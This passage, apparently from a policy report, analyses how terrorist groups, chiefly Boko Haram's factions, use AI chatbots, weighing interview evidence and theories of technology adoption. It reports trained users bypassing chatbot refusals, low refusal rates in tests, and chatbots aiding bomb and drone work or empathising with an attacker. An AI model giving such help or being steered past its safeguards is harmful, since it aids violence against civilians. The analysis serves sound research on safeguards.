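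Even so, the case weakens the idea that only isolated amateurs turn to chatbots. The cell had a specialist and links to a terrorist organisation, and one of its members apparently consulted a chatbot. The allegations have not been tested in court, but if true, this would be the first use of a chatbot by an organised group in a deadly plot, three years after ChatGPT's release.

### New capability or ordinary habit

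Many people, including some who plan attacks, now ask a chatbot what they would once have typed into a search engine. We should therefore expect chatbot logs to turn up in terrorism cases, as search histories did before, even if AI gives attackers no advantage. Wells predicted this in 2025 and warned that a growing number of cases might reflect everyday life more than innovation.

The suspects' ages make this explanation more plausible. Cook reports that around a third of the 486 people arrested in EU countries on suspicion of terrorism in 2025 were under 18, and young people account for much of the growth in chatbot use. Most of the teenagers in these cases seem to have used AI for the same kinds of tasks as their classmates. A 17-year-old Islamic State supporter detained by Singapore in 2024 had a chatbot write his pledge of allegiance and manifesto, according to The Daily Wire's *The Next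 Radical Shooter May Have An AI Assistant*.

Using a chatbot out of habit can still change what an attacker is able to do. A chatbot can explain the part of a bomb-making page that a particular reader has misunderstood, whereas a search engine returns the same page to everyone. CSIS expects this to make low-level attackers modestly more competent, though stress, inexperience and poor preparation will still ruin many attacks. That forecast seems reasonable, but the cases so far neither confirm nor refute it because there is no comparison group of similar plotters who did not use AI.

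Broekaert and Clarke expect chatbots to take over more of the advisory role once played by Islamic State's virtual planners. The planners also gave recruits friendship and encouragement. Michael Varga, who trains American law enforcement officers, thinks ordinary chatbots can do something similar without anyone intending it. He argues that they tend to agree with users, that people become attached to them, and that an extreme idea can come to seem normal over many sessions. Friends and relatives would be more likely than a chatbot to object.

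Varga's strongest example is Tumbler Ridge. Lawsuits against OpenAI allege that ChatGPT built up a detailed picture of the attacker's grievances over months and responded with empathy. These are one side's claims, and Varga accepts that the cases do not prove a causal pathway. He also developed a commercial system for monitoring conversations with AI, so he has an interest in the problem being taken seriously. If he is right, though, looking only at the technical information a chatbot supplied would miss its most important effect.

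The same case complicates Varga's claim that conversations with chatbots are almost invisible to the authorities, because OpenAI had information about the attacker that it did not pass to the police. Its automated systems reportedly flagged the attacker's account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. According to the lawsuits, several employees recommended telling the Canadian police, but the company closed the account instead, and the attacker opened another. OpenAI has since said that it would refer such an account to the police under its current rules.

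Nearly all the known cases in which the chatbot has been identified involve ChatGPT. This is partly because ChatGPT is so popular, and perhaps partly because hosted chatbots leave records. In Vienna the chat logs were the main evidence. Broekaert and Clarke found some Islamic State supporters recommending locally run models because of this risk. If plotters follow that advice, the number of known cases could fall while use rises.

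## Chatbots inside Boko Haram's two factions

Boko Haram's two factions in northeast Nigeria reportedly assigned teams of specialists to use chatbots, with foreign instructors, laptops and paid subscriptions, whereas most of the attackers in the European and North American cases consulted a chatbot alone. This account comes from *God has helped us, and so will AI*, a study by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, published in July 2026 by the university's Programme on AI Science & Policy. She concludes that terrorist groups have adopted AI faster and more systematically than earlier research had recognised.

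Boko Haram has been fighting the Nigerian state since 2009, and the conflict has killed about 43,000 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The movement now has two rival factions. One is ISWAP, the Islamic State affiliate that took up armed drones in 2024. The other is Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS), which journalists often call Boko Haram. Juelich uses that name for both factions.

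### The interviews

Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, who seldom talk to researchers about such things. Juelich told France 24, in *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), that the interviews were possible only after almost a decade of work on Boko Haram, and still took a lot of trust-building.

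Published accounts give different dates for the interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts most of them in 2023 and 2024, while France 24 dates the last ones to mid-2025. Juelich's own account, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), mentions summer 2025 and early 2026. The discrepancy may come from confusing the interviews with the events they covered. According to an AFP story carried by eNCA, *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, most of what the former members described happened in 2023 and 2024, and only one of them could speak about 2025.

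The study is therefore mostly about chatbots that were one to three years old when Juelich published it. It also relies on memories that were sometimes more than two years old.

### Trainers from abroad

Former ISWAP members said that foreign operatives came to their camps repeatedly between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders how to use AI. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters from across the faction's territory, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The instructors, whom the fighters called "the white guys", used a projector to show how a chatbot worked. A former commander recalled first seeing OpenAI's logo at a workshop in 2023 or 2024 (Chow, 2026, *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*).

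The trainers also brought laptops with encryption software, set up accounts and later helped users who got stuck. ASIS International reports that some of the training took place online. Former members repeatedly identified the wider Islamic State movement as the source. Those from JAS said their faction had also received training, but through different jihadist contacts.

Chatbots are designed for beginners, but part of the course dealt with getting past their safeguards, which ordinary customers have no reason to learn. The rest covered practical problems that a customer in a city hardly notices, such as how to pay for a foreign subscription or connect safely from a rebel camp. Islamic State had already solved these problems, so the Nigerian factions did not have to spend months working them out.

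Juelich argues that knowledge of AI is spreading through the same channels as earlier knowledge of weapons and drones. ISWAP's foreign drone trainers are one example, and the pattern fits Dass's emphasis on knowledge transfer. Juelich also infers that similar training has probably reached other Islamic State affiliates, because the organisation shares technical skills across its branches.

That inference is reasonable, but the evidence from elsewhere is thinner. The German broadcaster DW reports that researchers believe JNIM has used AI to help modify drones, and that extremists on Telegram exchange prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. *'Just ask Grok'* (2026), an Al Jazeera story reprinted by Dominican Republic Post, reports that researchers from Tech Against Terrorism, which monitors extremists online, got into a forum where Islamic State supporters taught one another to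 use AI. Swapping tips online is much easier than running courses in a war zone, and so far only the Boko Haram interviews describe trainers visiting camps to teach commanders how to use chatbots in combat.

### The AI units

Both factions set up specialist teams behind the front line, usually of five to 20 people. A former JAS commander described a team of 23 that worked from a solar-powered room. The teams included engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers. They asked the chatbots questions, turned the answers into advice for commanders and trained other users. They also managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, with help from Islamic State-linked contacts outside Nigeria. Former members named six products: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

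Ordinary fighters generally could not use these tools themselves. They passed questions up to a commander or a member of the AI unit, who typed them in and sent back the answers. Leaders limited access to trusted, trained people so that they could oversee how others used the tools.

If the former members' descriptions are accurate, the factions were using chatbots routinely within about two years of ChatGPT's release. The first training took place in 2023, and interviewees described organised use throughout 2024. The factions did not have to design or manufacture any hardware, and someone else had prepared the lessons.

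Juelich told AFP that the advantage of chatbots over the rest of the internet is that they give step-by-step instructions and let users ask specific questions. A fighter whose question goes through two other people loses much of that advantage, since he cannot easily ask what an answer meant or say that it didn't work. By contrast, bomb-makers often kept a laptop beside them, according to Dominican Republic Post, and went back to the chatbot whenever they ran into a problem.

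It is also uncertain how durable the units are. HSToday stresses that the skill no longer depended on any single member, an important strength in a group that keeps losing people. But the factions still relied on outsiders for accounts and payments. Nobody has reported how well a unit worked after losing its foreign contacts, which would be a harder test than losing one operator.

### What the factions asked about

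Former members said that before attacks they asked chatbots about explosives, faulty weapons, logistics and how to avoid detection. They also described sometimes asking for tactical advice during fighting, and using chatbots afterwards to review what had gone wrong.

Identifying captured equipment is probably the most plausible use. Insurgents who overrun an army base may capture weapons that none of them has been trained to operate. A chatbot can help to identify an unfamiliar weapon and explain how to maintain it, much as it would for a collector. The information usually exists already, but a chatbot helps them find it quickly without knowing the weapon's name.

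The claims about tactics are harder to judge. One former fighter said his group had once sent 200 men into an attack and lost 60 of them. With AI's help, he said, the group learned that sending 20 sometimes made more sense. Commanders might have learned the same lesson without a chatbot after losing nearly a third of an attacking force. But groups do repeat mistakes, and advice from a chatbot, which had no position to defend, may have made this one easier to admit. We cannot tell which happened from the quotation alone.

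The most worrying uses of AI involve bombs. Former members said AI had helped them make explosions more powerful and devices less dangerous to their own side. Some interviewees said they had used AI to build better armed drones, and Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* mentions questions about the explosives those drones carried. Here too the factions had other sources of help. Both had years of experience with bombs, and ISWAP had its foreign drone trainers.

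Chatbots sometimes refused to answer questions about weapons and attacks. Former members called the restrictions "manageable rather than prohibitive" and said trained users bypassed them. Many questions would not have triggered a refusal. Juelich distinguishes between requests with innocent uses and requests about explosives, where she thinks safeguards should have worked and did not. Even if safeguards had blocked all bomb-making advice, the factions could still have used chatbots for help with vehicle repair, supplies and much of their planning.

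### Jumping the trenches

In the study's most detailed account, ISWAP fighters attacked a Nigerian army base on motorcycles but could not get past the trenches around it. Some of them had seen a film in which motorcycles jumped over bridges, so commanders asked a chatbot how to jump a trench. Eighteen fighters reportedly died in training and eight mastered the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. A former member said the fighters were able to jump the next time they attacked.

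AI Incident Database's *Incident 1624* (2026) tentatively matches the story to an assault on the town of Kukawa on 25 November 2024, in which ISWAP fighters on motorcycles crossed defensive trenches. The match is uncertain because the study gives no exact date. The Nigerian press report behind the match does not mention AI, and its headline calls the battle a "decisive defeat" for Boko Haram. If this was the same attack, the jump worked but the assault failed.

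If the story is accurate, advice was a small part of what the attackers needed. The idea came from a film. The chatbot could explain how a jump works, but riders needed tacit knowledge that they could gain only through physical practice, and more than two of them died for each one who succeeded. We cannot calculate a death rate from these figures, because others may have trained without either dying or mastering the jump.

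The method was also practical only for a certain kind of group. ISWAP had motorcycles, somewhere to practise out of sight and commanders willing to lose 18 men before the attack began. Losing that many would have destroyed a clandestine cell in Europe, so the same chatbot answer would have been almost useless to it.

A better adviser might have questioned the plan. Armies have crossed ditches by simpler means for centuries, and a military engineer would probably have suggested one of those before a stunt from a film. We do not know whether the chatbot proposed alternatives, warned about the danger or gave poor instructions. If it only answered the question as asked, ISWAP may have lost more men through its help than it saved. One interviewee told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," but the motorcycle riders still went through a great deal of trial and error when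 using AI.

The figure of 18 deaths also deserves some caution, because it is very high for practice jumps and comes from the recollections of former members. But someone trying to make AI sound impressive would be unlikely to invent these deaths, which is a modest reason to believe that something like this happened. The example also supports Juelich's broader claim about attitudes, since commanders who kept training after so many deaths evidently took AI seriously.

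### Mass-casualty weapons

Some former members said the group had considered weapons capable of causing mass casualties, and some expressed openness to using them. Neither faction is known to have acquired chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Juelich describes their use of AI as conventional. She treats the remarks as a warning that terrorists might seek AI's help with chemical and biological weapons, not as evidence of a weapons programme.

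That distinction matters because Aum Shinrikyo had far more than openness to such weapons and still failed with biological ones. Former fighters' statements that they would have used such weapons are evidence of their own willingness, but only weak evidence of the organisation's plans. A person who left in 2024 may not know what the leadership discussed, or may be repeating what others said in camp.

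The interviews are relevant to one of the obstacles Aum faced, the risk of consulting an outside specialist. The Boko Haram factions reportedly had a system for taking technical questions to an adviser outside the group and passing the answers to commanders. Nothing in the study suggests that they had the laboratory, materials or practical experience to act on advice about biology. But if they ever sought these, they would already be used to asking for technical advice from outside the group.

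### How far to trust the accounts

The interviewees could know things that outsiders could not, but they also had reasons to shape their stories. A former commander may want to seem important, or to credit a chatbot for methods he would rather not discuss as his own. He may also overstate AI's role because the researcher asked about it. One former ISWAP commander said, "There is nothing we haven't received an answer on", although other members remembered refusals. He may have meant that someone always got an answer eventually, but his claim sounds partly like enthusiasm.

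Some features of the study make it unlikely that the accounts were entirely invented. The two factions are rivals, yet their former members described similar units and similar training from separate contacts. Repeat interviews let Juelich compare what the same person said on different occasions. The details are also rather mundane, and a propagandist would probably not boast about a projector, or about passing questions through a commander because ordinary fighters had no access.

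Accounts from 27 people can establish that something happened, if several of them knew about it directly, but not how often it happened or how typical their units were. Restricted access weakens the evidence further, because many members would have known the AI unit only through the answers it sent back. A respondent who typed the questions is a much better witness than one who heard in camp that "the AI" had recommended a plan.

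The delay before the interviews adds to the difficulty. Most of Juelich's interviewees had last been involved in 2024 but spoke in 2025 or 2026, when chatbots were much better and more familiar. They could easily have confused what an early model told them with what they later learned such models could do. *Boko Haram Mapping an Evolving Armed Constellation* (2024), a study of the factions' organisation by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, also relied on defectors, but two dozen of its interviewees had left only ten days to a month earlier.

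The largest gap in the evidence is how much AI improved the factions' abilities, which the study does not measure. Nor does it claim that AI enabled attacks they could not otherwise have carried out. ASIS International nevertheless quotes a passage saying that combined improvements "enabled complex operations", including coordinated drone attacks at several sites, that no single improvement would have made possible. To credit AI with such operations, we would need to know what the same fighters could have done without it, using search engines, videos, manuals and their foreign trainers, and nobody has that comparison.

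Better attacks have other plausible explanations. ISWAP has carried out more than 200 attacks and killed at least 500 people since it began an offensive in early 2025, according to *Boko Haram's intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence*, an article from ISS, an African security research institute. The article notes that espionage generally precedes the two factions' offensives. ISWAP had also just acquired armed drones. Most of Juelich's interviewees had left before this offensive, so their accounts cannot show that AI contributed to it.

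Finally, the fighters used older models with older safeguards. AI companies told The New York Times in July 2026 that their safety measures had improved greatly since 2024, and Juelich acknowledged to AFP that safeguards might have changed since the fighters left. The study did not test whether the same users could get past the newer safeguards, but other tests give some reason to doubt that these are reliable. ASIS International cites Tech Against Terrorism's finding that models refused only 57 per cent of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases, and the US Government Accountability Office obtained attack plans from four leading chatbots in tests it reported in November 2026. Newer models also give better answers. The interviews may therefore overstate how easily a trained group can get an answer today and understate how useful that answer would be.

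### Replies from experts and companies

Juelich says it would be a mistake to wait for perfect evidence. She calls for more research and wants governments and companies to share what they know sooner. She has also said that safeguards need testing against trained groups that try repeatedly, as well as against individuals who try once. She told the Washington Examiner, in *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), that good safeguards at one company do not solve the problem if other companies neglect theirs.

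That argument does not depend on the larger claims about uplift. A company can decide that its product should not help improve a bomb without knowing how many people the bomb would otherwise have killed. Uplift matters more for deciding how much effort governments should devote to AI compared with, say, drones or stolen weapons, and the interviews are much less useful for that decision.

Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, said the interviews supported what his own work had begun to find. In *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (Leiden University, 2026), he calls AI a "force multiplier" that makes existing tactics more effective without creating new forms of terrorism. This is a sensible reading of the interviews, since nearly everything the former members described was an older activity done with a new source of advice. But the term implies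 a gain, and no one has measured how large it was.

Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, describes the pattern as "operational assistance", such as surveillance, choosing targets and basic help with bombs. She said of the interviews, "Sitting alone, it's not perfect", but thought they could become very valuable alongside other information. She has proposed a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could combine intelligence, account data and research. This would address the study's main weakness, its reliance on memory. A provider may have records of what a user asked and when, and an intelligence agency may have a laptop captured from a camp. Either could confirm or contradict the interviews more convincingly than another interview could.

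In their replies to the *Washington Examiner*, OpenAI and Anthropic described their safeguards but neither confirmed nor disputed that Boko Haram had used their products. OpenAI said it bans terrorist activity, can disable accounts and works with the police. Anthropic said it combines automated protections with teams that look for threats, and added that no company could counter them alone.

Analysts and American officials quoted by The New York Times were more cautious than Juelich about AI's overall effect. They thought it was unlikely to transform terrorism overnight, because terrorist organisations usually adopt technology carefully and selectively. CSIS also expects the results to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". These views conflict less than the headlines suggested, because a group can build AI into its daily work within two years while its attacks change only gradually.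 Many companies have also adopted AI quickly and seen gradual effects.

War on the Rocks went further in its introduction to *When Boko Haram Learned to Prompt* (Juelich and Field, 2026), a podcast with Juelich, claiming that terrorist groups had taken up frontier AI faster than most governments. A fair comparison would require a common definition of adoption and evidence about governments, and the interviews provide neither. A small armed group can also start using a chatbot without the procurement rules and legal checks that slow down a ministry.

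### Why other researchers saw slow adoption

In June 2025 GNET described the use of AI by terrorist groups in Africa as emerging, "with little sophistication". It cited an article from that April reporting that ISWAP used AI to edit videos and written messages. If the former members are right, ISWAP already had a specialist unit advising its commanders. Three months later, Wells argued that adoption had been slow and scattered.

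These researchers may well have accurately described what they could see. France 24 points out that until Juelich's interviews, most evidence about jihadists' use of AI came from online forums, Telegram groups and published material. Groups publish propaganda to reach outsiders, so researchers can find it the day it appears. A question typed to a chatbot in a forest camp is recorded by the chatbot's provider and perhaps on a laptop, and neither record is public. Anyone studying the online material would therefore find mostly propaganda, even if the group used chatbots much more for weapons and tactics.

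The study was published in July 2026, about three years after the first training in 2023. It makes Broekaert and Clarke's warning about limited visibility more persuasive, but it does not show that similar units are hidden everywhere. Juelich describes Boko Haram as one of the most adaptable armed groups, and it had territory, experienced specialists and close ties to Islamic State. Militant groups can be slow to adopt technology on average even if one or two adopt it very quickly.

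Wells and Juelich also studied different things. Wells looked for new abilities in the cases he examined and found none, whereas Juelich asked who used AI and how they organised its use. Her interviewees believed that AI had helped them, but she did not set out to show that it had given them abilities they could not have got any other way. She could be right about the speed of adoption even if Wells is right that AI's effects had been small.

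Interviews with people who left other groups in the same years would help show how unusual Boko Haram is. If former members of JNIM or al-Shabaab described similar AI units without prompting, the case for rapid adoption would be much stronger. UNIDIR's notes from its conversations with recent defectors in mid-2024 might also be worth rereading, because ISWAP and JAS were supposedly running their AI units at the time. If the notes mention these units, they would be better evidence than more vivid accounts given two years later, because nobody was asking about chatbots yet.

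## Skill and organisation as limits on adoption

Boko Haram's factions reportedly had foreign instructors to show them how chatbots worked and specialist units to ask the chatbots questions. A group without either can start using the same chatbots just as soon, but may get much less out of them. Its members may lack the practical skill to act on the answers, or the group may be unable to change its training, roles and habits to use a new technology. Researchers studied both limits long before chatbots existed.

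### What a manual cannot teach

By the late 2000s it was conventional wisdom that militants could train for attacks online, without camps or practical experience. Michael Kenney, an American political scientist, disputed this in *Beyond the Internet* (2010), using two words from ancient Greek, techne and métis. Techne is abstract technical knowledge, which a teacher can break into small, explicit steps and write down. Métis is the practical knack that people develop by doing something repeatedly, and it is close to what other writers call tacit knowledge. Unlike techne, métis depends on the place, so learning to fight in the mountains of Afghanistan does not teach a man to live unnoticed in London.

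The argument is based on five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain, which Kenney describes in the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010). He interviewed militants, including former Guantánamo detainees, and dozens of police and intelligence officials, and checked their accounts against court documents. His full study, *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy, Final Report* (2008), concludes that militants learned bomb-making, shooting and surveillance mostly through hands-on training from other militants.

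Kenney compares two British plots. In 2007 a group that included doctors tried and failed to set off car bombs in London and Glasgow. In 2005 men whom Kenney calls petty criminals bombed London's Underground and a bus, and 56 people died, including the four bombers. Education was evidently no substitute for knowing how to make a bomb. But two of the 2005 bombers had trained in Pakistan, so the comparison shows the value of a teacher more clearly than the value of practice alone. Lohmann, in *Jihad on Main Street*, found that only seven of the 26 jihadist plots and attacks in the United States after September 2001 were serious, and that contact with veteran groups and access to training camps explained why some plotters could build serious bombs. People who travel to a camp may also be more determined than those who stay at home, which would make the training look more useful than it was.

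The local side of métis mattered even for al-Qaeda's most experienced men. Al-Qaeda originally wanted Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, who had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia, to fly aircraft in the attacks of September 2001. They struggled to rent a flat in southern California, let alone learn English and qualify as pilots. The job of flying went instead to Mohammed Atta and others who had lived in Germany for years. Criminal experience helped the men who bombed trains in Madrid in 2004. Several were drug dealers, and their contacts led them to a former miner who could get explosives.

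Militants need practice, but practising is also how they get caught. Some trainers let their students fire a weapon or set off a bomb only on the last day of a course. This protects the camp but sends the students home with little practice, so they make mistakes that an alert police officer can notice.

### A manual that answers questions

The manuals Kenney had in mind were fixed texts. Like teachers, chatbots answer follow-up questions, and many can also examine a photograph of a failed attempt. Some of what Kenney classed as métis may therefore no longer require a teacher.

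It is uncertain how much practical skill people can learn without a teacher. In the Boston laboratory trial, many novices learned to grow cells with neither a mentor nor AI. Some skills seem to need a teacher only until somebody films them or describes them well enough. The boundary between techne (knowledge that can be written down) and métis (knowledge gained through practice) therefore moves, and AI will probably move it further. But a photograph does not record how firmly a hand pressed or what happened a minute earlier, and a beginner may not know which detail to photograph.

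A chatbot could have helped most with Kenney's examples of local knowledge. Finding a flat, understanding a lease and writing to a landlord in English are ordinary tasks that no safeguard would block. Al-Hazmi and al-Mihdhar would probably have coped better in California with a chatbot. But it would not have made them pilots, and it could not have given the Madrid bombers a drug dealer's reputation among people who sell stolen goods.

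AI changes other obstacles less. An attacker still has to obtain materials, and a supplier may become suspicious of a stranger. A chatbot that keeps encouraging a frightened attacker might help him keep his nerve, as Islamic State's handlers did in Germany, but encouragement doesn't replace experience. ISWAP's motorcycle riders got an answer from a chatbot about how to jump a trench, and still reportedly lost 18 men learning to do it.

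AI could make militants either harder or easier to detect. If it helps a militant learn more from each failure, he needs fewer tests and is less likely to be seen. But a hosted chatbot may keep a record of his questions, and his neighbours can still notice the purchases, smells and noise whether the model is hosted or local.

### Cost and organisational change

A group can have skilled people and still fail to use them. Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, which he developed mainly for national armed forces, addresses this problem. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz argues that anyone adopting a military innovation needs the money to buy or build it and the internal capacity to change recruitment, training or operations to suit it. The more an innovation requires of either, the more slowly it spreads and the fewer adopt it.

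Lin-Greenberg, in *Emerging Technology + International Security*, a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, arranges Horowitz's examples by these two demands.

| | Little organisational change | Much organisational change |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost** | Fast spread: chemical warfare | Medium spread: blitzkrieg, suicide bombing |
| **High cost** | Medium spread: nuclear weapons | Slow spread: aircraft carriers |

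These ratings depend on the adopter, as the position of chemical warfare shows. It was cheap and easy for states that already had chemical industries and armies, but Aum Shinrikyo had to build its own factory and then ran it badly. A forecaster therefore has to consider everything a particular group would need to use a technology, because the price of the equipment may be the smallest part.

Horowitz lists three signs that an organisation can change: it defines its purpose broadly, it experiments, and it is young. He told CNAS (2010) that the routines that helped an established organisation master older methods can become "a virtual albatross". Senior members may also resist a method that makes their expertise less valuable.

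### The spread of suicide bombing

Suicide bombing is a good test of the theory because the technology was simple. A bomb cost $150 by one widely quoted estimate, and most of the groups concerned could already make explosives. If equipment were the main obstacle, nearly all of them could have adopted the method soon after Hezbollah's campaign in Lebanon made it famous in 1983.

The organisational demands were much larger. Groups had traditionally taught their members to avoid capture and resist interrogation, skills a suicide attacker does not need. They now had to find people willing to kill themselves, keep them committed until the attack and replace them afterwards. The Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka selected attackers from an elite unit. Hamas began with trained members, then recruited outsiders for single attacks to avoid losing more of its own experts.

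Of the 233 groups in Horowitz's statistical tests, 41 had adopted suicide bombing by 2006. He had no direct measure of how flexible each group was, so he used its age, from its founding to 2006. He also recorded each group's motives, whether it originated in Lebanon, in Israel or the Palestinian territories, or in post-invasion Iraq, and whether it had strong links to al-Qaeda. He then used logistic regression to estimate how each factor changed a group's odds of adopting suicide bombing when the others stayed the same.

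Older groups were less likely to have adopted, but the effect was significant only among religious groups. A religious group in its first five years had a 50 to 60 per cent chance of adopting. This fell to 27 per cent at fifteen years, 15 per cent at twenty-two and below 1 per cent at fifty-one. Horowitz's coefficients imply that each additional year cut a religious group's odds by about a tenth. Non-religious groups had less than a 10 per cent chance even when young.

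Links to earlier adopters mattered too. Groups with strong ties to al-Qaeda had about six times the odds of adopting, again judging by the coefficients. Horowitz traced contacts between groups and found that nearly every adopter had a connection to an earlier one. Before al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998, Osama bin Laden sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah, despite serious religious differences. Hamas had its own opportunity to learn from Hezbollah after Israel deported 415 Palestinians, most of them Hamas members, to Lebanon in 1992. Other connections were indirect, as when reports of the Tamil Tigers' suicide vests inspired Hamas to use something similar.

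The Provisional IRA is Horowitz's main example of a capable group that never adopted suicide bombing. It judged an operation partly by whether its own volunteers survived. It did sometimes force outsiders to deliver car bombs by threatening their families.

### Was it age, or the times?

The result on age is less secure than it looks. In *The spread of military innovations*, the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli reanalysed the case and concluded that it does not support Horowitz's theory. They explained the problem with his measure more fully in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015). Because he counted every group's age up to 2006, a group that formed in 1983 and lasted one year has an age of 23. Such a group had no time to become bureaucratic, and it existed before most groups had seen a suicide campaign. Gilli and Gilli also point out that 18 of the 41 adopters formed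 after the attacks of September 2001. These groups may have adopted suicide attacks because they were more flexible than older groups, or because they formed at a time when jihadists admired such attacks.

Horowitz replied that his theory predicts a difference between groups founded before and after the method appeared in the early 1980s. That makes his coding easier to understand, but it does not separate the effect of flexibility from the effect of the period. The Gillis instead used size to measure flexibility, expecting from management research that large organisations would struggle to adopt the method, but they found that size had either no effect or a positive one.

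The Gillis also object that Horowitz assumed every group had an interest in suicide bombing, so any group that didn't adopt it must have been unable to. They argue instead that groups adopt the method when their enemies are hard to attack by other means, which they estimated from the number of tanks and other armoured vehicles a state had per hundred soldiers. Groups facing more heavily armoured states were more likely to adopt, and with this measure included, the key variable in Horowitz's theory was not significant in seven of the Gillis' nine models. The data end in 2001, and the measure is crude because most suicide bombers attack buildings and other fixed targets. But about three-quarters of suicide attacks were against security or political targets, which are usually well guarded. Culture may also matter. Braun and Genkin (2014) argue in *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide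 Bombings* that a collectivist culture makes it easier for a group to adopt the method.

Evidence from other technologies supports the Gillis on motive. Cryptocurrency requires little skill or reorganisation, yet most militants ignored it because couriers and hawala still worked. Capacity explains little when a group sees no reason to change. It explains more when a group wants a technology but takes years to get it or never does, as with Aum and sarin or the IRA and mortars.

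Horowitz's evidence on links holds up better than his evidence on age. He accepts that groups may decide to adopt first and look for a teacher afterwards, which would make the link a result of the decision, but replies that they would not need a teacher if the method were easy to copy. In separate work, the Gillis themselves found that organisation limits the spread of drone warfare.

### Old groups that keep changing

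The 15 militant groups in RAND's study of adaptation did not become rigid in every respect as they aged. Their rate of change stayed high for decades after the first five years, the period emphasised in the study's headline. For the study, Vasseur and colleagues chose ten insurgencies, three terrorist groups and two drug cartels from 135 candidates, and two researchers recorded each group's changes from published histories.

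Continued change by established groups fits Horowitz's theory, because he expects them to be good at improving what they already do and bad at changes that disrupt their whole way of working. The IRA's engineering units, for example, kept improving its bombs and mortars for a generation. All 15 groups in the study adopted new military equipment or technology at some point, so a group's age is a poor reason to expect it to ignore AI, though an older group may be more likely to fit AI into old habits.

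The groups also differed greatly from one another. After it emerged, Boko Haram made an average of 31 kinds of change per period, compared with about 9.5 for the FARC in Colombia. *Membership Diversity and Tactical Adaptation Within Violent Non-State Organizations* (Dunford, 2018) compares Boko Haram with Abu Sayyaf, a jihadist group in the Philippines. Boko Haram experimented constantly with explosives, while Abu Sayyaf mostly repeated one basic method. Alliances do not easily explain the difference, since both groups aligned first with al-Qaeda and later with Islamic State. Nor does age, since each group made one of its most important innovations more than a decade after its founding.

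Dunford's explanation is that groups whose members have varied knowledge have more ideas to combine. He cannot observe what members know, so he estimates the diversity of their knowledge from the ethnic populations a group was exposed to, which is a rough proxy. Whatever the cause, Boko Haram was unusually adaptable long before its members used chatbots, so its AI units are a poor guide to what an average group would do with AI.

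### Teachers and safe places

The most common change in RAND's study was forming a partnership with another armed group. Vasseur and colleagues recorded it in 77 of the 99 periods in which groups changed anything, and in 14 of the 15 groups. An earlier study of 11 groups, RAND (2007), helps explain what such partners gain. Jemaah Islamiyah, an Indonesian jihadist group, taught bomb-making to militants on the Philippine island of Mindanao. The Provisional IRA trained the FARC in mortars and other weapons in a part of Colombia from which the government had withdrawn its forces, although the two organisations had little ideology in common.

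Both bargains included safe territory. Jemaah Islamiyah got a refuge, and the IRA reportedly got cash and somewhere to experiment with its own weapons. Safe territory removes Kenney's dilemma because students can practise as often as they like where police cannot reach them. RAND credits the training with making the Philippine groups more effective and helping to increase their attacks between 2003 and 2005, although the published summary does not separate the training's effect from other causes.

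Brian Jackson, one of the researchers, said that shared benefit usually drove these relationships. That has protected the public, because an isolated man with a grievance has no refuge or money to offer a group like the IRA, so it has no reason to train him. He can use a chatbot without offering anything in return. It can give him only the part of the training that words and pictures convey, but previously he had no teacher.

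### What different uses of AI demand

Uses of AI differ in what they require of an organisation at least as much as chemical warfare and aircraft carriers do. The table ranks four kinds of use by how much a militant group would have to change to adopt them, starting with the easiest. The ranking is a judgement based on the earlier cases, because there is little direct evidence on the last two uses. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps by itself.

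| Use of AI | What the group must change | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for advice, translating, making propaganda | Almost nothing | Messaging apps |
| Running a shared advice service for fighters | Choose and train operators, manage accounts, set rules for access | Boko Haram's AI units |
| Directing many agents on a long project | Divide up the work, check the results, keep the project secret, act on what it produces | Islamic State's virtual planners |
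| Combining AI with drones or other weapons | Add AI specialists to a working weapons programme with parts, workshops, test sites and trained crews | Islamic State's drone unit |

A lone attacker can manage the first use within minutes, which is why it has appeared in so many plots. The second took Boko Haram's factions perhaps a year or two, with outside help. Directing agents takes management as well as software skills, because someone has to know what to ask for and notice when an agent has confidently done the wrong thing. Aum's leaders could not do this with human scientists. Weapons are the most demanding use because a software fault may show up only in a field test, and each test uses up equipment and attracts attention. A group that already flies drones would have much less to change than one starting from nothing.

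The weakness of this ranking is that AI might itself provide the organisational skill a group lacks, which would make the third use nearly as easy as the first. RAND's older work on terrorist learning divides it into acquiring, interpreting, distributing and storing knowledge, and AI can help with all four. It can find information, suggest why an attack failed, translate the lesson for another branch and keep a searchable record that remains after the person who learned it dies. Three people with capable AI agents might be able to do planning and paperwork that once needed thirty.

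Using AI agents in place of people would also remove some of the obstacles that Horowitz describes, because fewer members would defend an old method to protect their standing. The group would have fewer quarrels over money and fewer potential police informants, though the company that hosts the agents may report what it sees.

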